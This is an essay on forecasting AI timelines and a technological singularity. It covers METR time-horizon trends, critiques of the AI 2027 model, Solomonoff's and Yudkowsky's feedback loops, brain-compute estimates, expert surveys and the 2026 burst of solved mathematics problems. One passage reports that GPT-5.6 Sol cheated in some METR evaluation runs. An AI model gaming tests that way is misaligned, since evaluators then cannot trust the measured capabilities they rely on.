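The forecasters expected acceleration because they thought that going from week-long to year-long tasks required fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones, and because METR had seen time horizons double faster since 2024. The critic answered that AI systems have far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from, and that many curves fit a recent speed-up. In one comparison, two superexponential curves with three adjustable constants each fitted METR's data closely, but one reached infinity by 2030, when the other had reached a time horizon of only a few months. The second objection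 is more damaging because it applies even if the forecasters were right that growth would accelerate.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, read the critique before publication. He disagreed with its general approach but dropped one argument, made the 10% figure uncertain in a new version, and agreed that the circulated chart did not represent the model. The team replaced the model in December 2025. When a reader set the new model so that time horizons grew exponentially with computing effort, it predicted full automation of coding only in 2042, whereas the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, was late 2029 at the time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed this disagreement among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. By August 2026, the three preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

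Early results went against the superexponential curve. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that its chart required a time horizon of four hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes in August. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

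Their forecasts then moved earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was mid-2028, partly because of a shorter doubling time and partly because the required time horizon was lowered from three years to one. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now believed AI was causing. Their simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and most extend a straight line or an exponential to a threshold. The group has returned to 2027 without relying on the time horizon doubling faster and faster.

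### What the newest measurements favour

The time between doublings has fallen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A superexponential trend could produce this pattern, but because the periods overlap, so could a single switch to a faster exponential around 2024. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. With the old, smaller set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

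Part of the speed-up may come from the time-horizon scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o (2024) had a time horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) had one of about an hour. Models therefore crossed much of this easy range during the period of fast growth.

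The doubling time is still the most dependable part of METR's results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The individual time horizons are much less certain, and the latest ones have the most influence on any date forecast from the trend.

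In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that AI would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, the score of the previous model, Opus 4.5, to 66 hours, more than three doublings higher.

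METR's test was running out of difficult tasks, and METR warns that estimates of a model's time horizon, the task length at which it would fail half the time, are unreliable above 16 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. eWeek's July 2026 report on the evaluation gives 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. When a model can do nearly every task in a test, its time horizon is far beyond the longest task, and small changes in its score raise the estimate sharply. The time horizon can then seem to approach infinity because the test lacks harder tasks, which can mislead anyone fitting a hyperbola.

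METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale and provides a check that doesn't depend on task length. The research group Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly along a straight line. In November 2026 its newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate, so the jump beat the trend. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math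 benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had earlier put Astra at 166, not 169, and that three-point difference is more than half the size of the jump.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a clearer change of pace in a similar index that Anthropic keeps for its own models, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, 1.9 times as fast. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

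If the rate of improvement is assumed to follow a hyperbola, proportional to 1/(T − t), two slopes are enough to calculate the end date T. The baseline in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) is the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If the average rate over the following year is 1.9 times that baseline, T falls in autumn 2027. A ratio of 2.9 puts T in early 2027, and a ratio of 1.1 puts it in 2039. The same figures also fit two straight lines, which have no end date. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) matches them quite well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one.

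The measurements favour exponential growth in time horizons that has sped up at least once, and a roughly linear rise in the Epoch index with a possible recent upturn. They don't rule out a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a distant date, but they can be explained without one.

They don't show a slowdown either. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how a team from Wharton fitted an S-curve to METR's data in early 2026, and the next model landed well above the curve. METR doesn't fit S-curves to its data, because such fits are unreliable until growth has begun to slow.

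### What a fit must show before its date means anything

Data support a convergence date only if the fit beats an exponential when the forecaster treats both curves alike, and if the error rises as the date moves earlier or later. If the error keeps falling as the date moves later, or if the range of plausible dates has no upper end, the data don't identify a date. The LessWrong fit failed both tests, and four of Pedersen's five series failed the second.

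The date should also stay roughly the same after reasonable changes, such as leaving out the newest model, replacing some of the tasks or using another superexponential curve. The date from the AI 2027 curve was too sensitive, since changing 10% to 5% doubled the wait.

The fitted quantity has to be able to keep growing and has to measure something people care about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the top two models on the Epoch index met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A curve fitted to benchmark results could therefore reach infinity while AI systems still failed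 at ordinary office work.

Finally, the forecaster has to publish the date and wait. In the worked case, doublings that shrink by 10% put the time horizon only 31% above a plain exponential after one year, which is too small a gap to detect because METR's estimates can be wrong by a factor of two. After two years, with 16 of the 40 months remaining, the horizon is 6.5 times as long as under the exponential, and a test with enough difficult tasks could detect that.

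## Machine intelligence as the cause that brings other milestones together

I. J. Good's argument gives a reason to expect new medicines, materials and energy sources at the same time. If machines take over invention, discoveries in every field would depend on the same supply of researchers, and a sudden increase in that supply would bring many of those discoveries forward together. A curve fitted to AI progress gives no such reason, because it can at best date milestones in AI.

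### The two parts of Good's argument

Good was working in Oxford when he published the argument in 1965, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. The best-known part of the argument is the intelligence explosion, in which an "ultraintelligent" machine designs better machines, which design better ones still. The argument also extends to all other inventions, because inventing anything is an intellectual activity. The first such machine is therefore, as Good put it, "the last invention that man need ever make".

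Such a machine could clearly design a better one, but the improvements would not necessarily continue. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier. From 1959 it saved researchers time, including the Xerox engineers who were designing the next photocopier. This feedback loop died out almost at once. The same could happen with AI if the first AI systems to do research doubled the ability of the next generation, that generation managed only a 1.5-fold improvement, and later gains kept shrinking.

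Only the claim about all other inventions implies that milestones would converge, and it is the least developed. Good's definition covers intellectual activities, but a new drug or engine also takes laboratories, factories and time.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, turned the feedback loop into equations and attached dates. He listed seven milestones, all of them in AI:

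| Milestone | When he expected it |
|---|---|
| A. Modern AI research begins, at a summer meeting at Dartmouth College | 1956 |
| B. A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, most likely 2 to 25 |
| C. A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 or 10 years after B |
| D. A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | 5 or 10 years after B |
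| E. A machine that solves problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F. Machines with the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G. Machines with many times that capacity | About 11 years after F |

If "a few years" means three, his likelier range for the general theory puts the last milestone between about 2016 and 2044.

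The equations describe what happens once AI systems match the computer science community. Let c be the size of that community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on AI researchers, measured by the share of the original community that it would buy at the starting price. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Spending adds researchers, and it adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. A larger community, in turn, makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone doubled the computing power per dollar every four years, which gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large would do it in two years. Combining the equations gives

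dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, growth is hyperbolic and c reaches infinity on a definite date, which he called the "infinity point". He put it 4.62 years away if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives slightly shorter times of 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore delays the infinity point by only 17 years. With R at 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to grow tenfold and 10.9 years to grow a hundredfold, so most of the growth comes in the final year.

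To get a calendar date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He treated 10,000 such machines as equal to the computer science community, and they would have cost $100 billion. If their price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in 40 years, to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives an R of 0.1, which puts the infinity point in about 2036.

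He expected growth by a factor of at least 100, but not infinite growth. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine the advances of the previous hundred years, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear power and computers, all arriving in a single year. His forecast gives a cause for the milestones converging, and assumes that a hundred times as many researchers would make discoveries a hundred times as fast.

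Solomonoff also acknowledged that computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, and that for those still undiscovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". The date of 2036 also requires the software to be ready by 2025, although he allowed up to 50 years for the general theory alone.

### Researchers who run on the computers they improve

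Forethought summarizes Solomonoff's model as a series of waits of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, which is simpler than the model he published. This series matches an argument that Yudkowsky (1996) posted to a mailing list for Extropians, a group of technological optimists. He argued that if the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve, computing power doubles every two "subjective" years, as the programs experience them. Each doubling then takes half as much calendar time as the last, so computing power goes to infinity four years after computers match human researchers. In an essay from the same period, Yudkowsky put that match at around 2035, which implies infinity in about 2039.

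Yudkowsky was answering Robin Hanson, who had pointed out that the difficulty of getting smarter might grow so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that his loop would outpace any growth in a task's difficulty. But in his loop every doubling takes the same two years of work, which is the assumption Hanson questioned. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, each wait is three-quarters of the one before, and the waits add up to eight years. If each takes twice as much work, the faster computers only offset the extra work, and every wait is two years. If the work grows any faster than that, progress slows down.

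Hanson returned to the subject in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), writing that the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened in proportion to the number of people developing it, though he asked whether anyone had figures. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that the series of doublings was only meant to illustrate positive feedback and was not a plausible scenario, because nothing justified extending it indefinitely. He still considered it pessimistic because it counted only faster thinking, not better thinking.

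In the later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if the chip maker Intel gave its engineers much faster computers. He expected the 18-month doubling time to change by only about a month, because computing speed wasn't what held the engineers up. The loop therefore needs AI systems that do the engineers' thinking, since better tools for human engineers would have much less effect.

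### How a brain estimate becomes a date

Dating any of these loops requires a forecast of when machines will match human researchers. Forecasters have usually estimated the brain's computing power, then extrapolated the fall in computing prices to find when a cheap machine would match it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected home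 computers to reach that level before 2030.

His earlier estimates were lower. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gives the history:

| Time of the estimate | Brain's operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | About a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | Ten years later |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 20 years later |
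| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The first two dates depended on somebody paying for a huge project, and nobody did. In the last estimate, the machine needed ten times as much power as in the one before, at a tenth of the price, which made the target a hundred times harder. The date hardly moved because prices had begun to fall faster.

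Other estimates of the brain's computing power are higher. In a commentary on Moravec's article, Sandberg objected that the retina is unusual nerve tissue and estimated about 10¹⁶ from signals between groups of brain cells. Kurzweil also used 10¹⁶ for a machine that does the same job as each region of the brain. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, gives 10¹⁹ for simulating the important details of every neuron and connection.

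A thousandfold disagreement matters less than one might expect. If computing prices fall by a factor of g each year, underestimating the computing power needed by a factor of E makes the date too early by (log E)/(log g) years. A thousandfold underestimate therefore makes the date about 10 years too early at the rate Kurzweil assumed, with computing power per dollar doubling every year. The error is 15 years at Schmidhuber's 2022 rate of a hundredfold per decade, and about 23 years at the rate of 1.35-fold a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite for the graphics chips used in AI.

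| Error in the brain estimate | Delay at 1,000-fold per decade | Delay at 100-fold per decade | Delay at 1.35-fold per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 years | 5 years | 7.7 years |
| 100-fold | 6.7 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 1,000-fold | 10 years | 15 years | 23 years |
| 100,000-fold | 17 years | 25 years | 38 years |

A thousandfold error shifts the forecast by only ten years if prices keep falling at Kurzweil's rate, but by 23 years at the rate for graphics chips. The last row covers the whole gap between Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁹.

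### Kurzweil's figures for 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020, and researchers to have working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He therefore predicted that hardware and software together would match human intelligence by 2029.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's calculation for 2045. Ten billion people, each capable of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, have a combined capacity of 10²⁶. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times as much, so the machines made each year would already match the human total. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶, and a year's production would come to 10³⁵, a billion times the human total.

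Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per $1,000 in about 13 years is a billionfold gain. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year, it would take 30 years and end in the early 2060s. He got an earlier date by assuming that the doubling time would keep shrinking, as it had from three years early in the twentieth century to one year by 2005. This produces a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate grows exponentially but which stays finite at every date. He rejected a hyperbola because infinite knowledge seemed impossible with finite matter and energy. Even with the shrinking doubling time, a formula in his appendix gives about 2049 as the year when $1,000 buys the computing power of the human race, four years after his date for the singularity.

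AI Impacts asks why the disruption should wait until the 2040s if manufacturers produce machines equal to all of humanity every year from the early 2030s. Kurzweil's answer was that those machines would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough.

### Why matching hardware is not enough

A machine that performs as many operations per second as a brain still needs a program. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who commented on Moravec's article in 1998, guessed that less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer the power of Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed, and the rest was "merely" a small matter of programming.

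Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. AI Impacts points out that he never converted this into a rate of software progress or compared it with the rate for hardware, so he had no grounds for expecting the two to be ready together.

Moravec thought that computing power set the pace of AI, and cited chess, image analysis and speech recognition, which had improved as computers did. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, replied that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computing power limited progress there. The fields they chose instead seemed limited by how much a program knew, and faster machines would not necessarily help.

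Later developments support Moravec on this point, because much of an AI system's knowledge now comes from training, and larger training runs produce better systems. But this link between hardware and software doesn't make matching the brain's speed a meaningful threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does by adulthood. A machine could therefore match the brain's speed long before anyone could afford to train it to a human level, and better training methods could narrow that gap on the same hardware.

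### A century of progress in a decade

Recent versions of the argument forecast a finite speed-up instead of infinite progress. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century" (*Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). He was open to the idea of a thousand years' progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years' progress in one year, which Solomonoff had imagined.

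The compressed century would begin only once powerful AI exists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away or considerably further off, and used 2027 as an illustration. If the compressed century began then, it would end between 2032 and 2037.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar claim about technology in general. To show how this would feel, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. At that speed, people would walk on the moon in mid-1929, the first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

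Their calculation starts from the growth of research effort. The number of human researchers, adjusted for quality, rises by about 4% a year. They estimate that the research effort AI systems can supply was growing at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability became about ten times cheaper each year and the computing power available for running models rose 2.5-fold. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI matches the human contribution, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

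They then use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = αS^λ A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, progress gets harder as technology advances. The model uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. If the number of researchers grows 4% a year, the growth rate of technology settles at 0.75 × 4%/2.4 = 1.25% a year.

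A century of progress in a decade requires ten times that rate for ten years. To reach that pace immediately, research effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Effort then has to grow by 40% a year to offset increasing difficulty, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 600-fold. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-millionfold in the decade after it matches human effort, which corresponds to more than 300 years of progress under the equation.

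AI researchers have been less sure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate of the chance of explosive progress was 20% within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and 80% within thirty years. These answers had barely changed since 2016. They suggest that many researchers accept that machine intelligence could speed up other technologies but doubt that the advances would arrive all at once.

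### When research keeps getting harder

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the effective number of researchers had risen about 20-fold since 1930 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. If that increase did not speed up progress, more research effort from machines might not speed it up much either.

MacAskill and Moorhouse took their values of λ and β from the same study, so their 600-fold figure already includes the effect. The objection is strong against Solomonoff, who assumed that progress keeps pace with the number of researchers. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, a hundred times as much effort makes research only about 30 times as fast, even before ideas get harder to find.

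But the equation's parameters come from a period in which research effort grew 20-fold, and the forecast applies them to a ten-millionfold increase. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different equation in which progress depends on the logarithm of effort, as it might if extra researchers soon ran out of work they could do in parallel. A ten-millionfold increase then makes progress about 13 times as fast, and the 600-fold increase makes it less than 6 times as fast. This equation ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that the case is no longer clear when that difficulty is included. Twentieth-century data can't show which equation holds at such high levels of effort.

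The philosopher David Thorstad applies the same worry to the intelligence explosion. He argues that Good's conclusion requires growth to stay fast until machines far surpass people, even though improvements get harder to find and hardware runs into physical limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply with estimates that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled performance in several areas of software. Under that condition, each wait in Yudkowsky's loop is shorter than the last. They see a roughly even chance that AI research would accelerate itself in this way. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that such a loop requires only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research, not a sudden leap in ability.

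Thorstad also argues that fast growth in computing has produced much slower growth in ability. Princeton CITP makes the point with chess, where computers' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. That is good evidence against assuming that twice the computing power means twice the intelligence. But the shape of the line depends on the scale. Every 400 rating points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in those odds. Good's argument depends on how much sooner a better machine would design its successor, which neither scale measures.

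### Experiments, factories and approvals

If a drug takes ten years to develop and two of those years are spent waiting for patients to respond, even infinitely fast thinking could speed up the work only fivefold. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to remove nine-tenths of the time it now takes. Chip factories set a similar limit on the loops that Solomonoff and Yudkowsky described. If three months of a two-year doubling consist of building and testing that can't be sped up, chips can improve at most eight times as fast as before.

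Institutions also cause delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key American meeting on approving a COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring the regulator to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

They answer that abundant AI researchers could plan each experiment far more carefully, get more out of existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, supports their argument. They estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to match what it produced in one year. But a protein's shape doesn't fully reveal how it behaves in the body, so drug developers still have to run experiments and trials.

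Their other reply is that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. Their claim about the total could then hold, but with much less convergence, because milestones in different fields would arrive at very different times. The famous conjectures that AI systems proved in 2026 fit this pattern, since a proof needs no laboratory. Amodei can't use the same defence, because his forecast is about biology and medicine, where experiments and trials take up much of the time.

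### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's date for a different reason. They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more special cases and new theories they need to explain it, a problem they called the "complexity brake". Better scanners would produce more data every year, but understanding of the brain would not grow exponentially, and without that understanding nobody could write the software for machine intelligence, even if the hardware was cheap.

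Kurzweil replied that the brain can't be as complicated as they feared, because the human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information once its repetitions are compressed, and the brain's design takes up only part of that. But instructions that short can still be hard to decipher, because a genome builds a brain only inside a growing embryo, through chemistry that biologists don't fully understand.

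AI developers have since built language models by training large networks on text, without first working out how the brain handles language. Allen and Greaves's objection therefore still counts against the route Kurzweil described, in which researchers would model the whole brain by the mid-2020s, but much less against his date for human-level machines. The objection also applies to the research such machines would do next. A living cell is as full of special cases as a brain, and this complexity would also slow machines trying to cure diseases, although more researchers would be available to work on the problem.

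## Do machines match human abilities at one date or at many?

A forecast that gives one year for "human-level AI" assumes that machines will match very different human abilities at about the same time. We can check that assumption against the dates researchers have given for separate abilities and the record of which abilities machines have already matched.

### What AI researchers expected, task by task

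Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues started the best-known series of surveys in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the dates that 352 machine-learning researchers, 21% of those contacted, gave for 32 milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the third round, held in October 2023, which drew 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted. The forecasts from that round are now old, but no other survey has covered so many separate tasks with so many researchers.

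The 2023 round covered 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once a leading laboratory could build a system for it within a year, whether or not anyone chose to. Each researcher judged four tasks and gave three year-and-probability pairs for each. The survey team fitted a curve to each set of three points and averaged the curves.

Most tasks had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Six were expected to take longer:

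| Task | Wait from 2023 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 years | 2035 |
| Replicate a machine-learning study | 12 years | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 years | 2040 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper | 19 years | 2042 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 years | 2045 |
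| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 years | 2050 |

Most of the 39 dates cluster before 2034, and the choice of tasks explains much of this. Many of the tasks were problems that AI researchers were already working on, such as Atari games and translation, and such problems tend to be just beyond what existing systems can do. A list with more trades and more kinds of nursing could have produced a quite different spread of dates.

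### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The survey's combined forecast also gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A separate group of respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

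| Survey | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought more obstacles to mind. Some people may also have associated physical work with "occupations" but not with "tasks", or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

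A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Researchers who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The survey's 2047 date combines both sets of answers, and nobody knows which wording gives the better forecast.

The gap between tasks and occupations may also reflect two ways of imagining AI. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, each with an even chance of being automated by 2040. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that machines can do the whole job by then is about 1 in 1,000. Each task would need a 93% chance for the whole job to have an even one. Someone who thinks about tasks separately should therefore give a late date for the last one. The convergence claim requires nearly the same date for one task as for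 all of them, which a forecaster can give by imagining a single general system that learns everything.

The 2023 answers don't fit the second picture very well. They also conflict with each other, since machines can't do every task by 2047 if one of those tasks, solving a famous mathematics problem, takes until 2050. However, the difference is only three years, and different people answered the two questions.

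### Newer forecasts

Forecast dates have moved earlier since those surveys began. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts made between April and May 2026 by a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and policy researchers. The panel considered a commercial AI system that could outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast for the year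 was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The year 2050 applies only if the system arrives this century, so the overall chance of arrival passes 50% later, in the late 2050s. The panel's superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047, and neither date covers physical work.

The experts also disagree widely about single milestones. In the panel's first round, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter at about 30% or less. AI helped to solve one in 2026, well before the date that even the more confident quarter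 was considering. The panel made its 2050 forecast before that autumn's results in mathematics and may since have revised it.

### The abilities machines have matched so far

The dates on which machines matched people at well-known tasks are easier to agree on, as long as the human standard is stated:

| Year | Ability | Human standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Chess | The world champion, Garry Kasparov |
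| 2011 | The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Two of its most successful champions |
| 2015 | Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories | The error rate of one trained person, about 5% |
| 2016 | Go | Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players |
| 2019 | Six-player poker | Leading professionals |
| 2025 | Olympiad mathematics | A gold-medal score among the best school students |
| 2026 | Famous open problems in mathematics | Problems that no person had solved |

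The intervals are 14, 4, 1, 3, 6 and 1 years. They are shorter after 2011 than before, but they don't shrink steadily, and without the quiz show there would be a gap of 18 years followed by a gap of 1. This list has the same weakness as the historical ones, because people remember the contests that attracted attention. Still, the list shows that 29 years separate chess from open problems in mathematics, although a person in 1997 might have thought both required the same sort of intelligence.

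Machines have also taken very different amounts of time to advance from ordinary human ability to the best. The program Mac Hack beat a person in a chess tournament in 1967, but Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 30 years later. Progress in mathematics was much faster. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school problems were still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems written for top experts. Less than a year later, they were solving famous open problems.

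That speed supports the idea that a machine can cross the human range suddenly, but it applies to one subject, and progress within that subject was uneven. Computers have outdone people at arithmetic since the 1940s, yet early language models could not reliably multiply. The mathematician Daniel Litt discussed this unevenness in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, recorded when an olympiad gold medal was still a fair guide to what the best models could do.

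### Bunching in mathematics

In 2026 many mathematical milestones arrived together. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. The most resolved in any earlier year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025. One of the problems resolved in 2026 was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on November 20 with the company's internal Claude models.

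This is better evidence of bunching than most lists in the history of the singularity idea, because counting mentions depends less on the compiler's taste. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI systems did more than find counterexamples to false conjectures.

OpenAI's October 2026 release shows how one system can reach many milestones at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model solved 63% of these in full and special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of the computing that ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscribers use. Once a model can solve one problem of a given difficulty, its owner can run it on all the others the same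 week, which no human mathematician could do.

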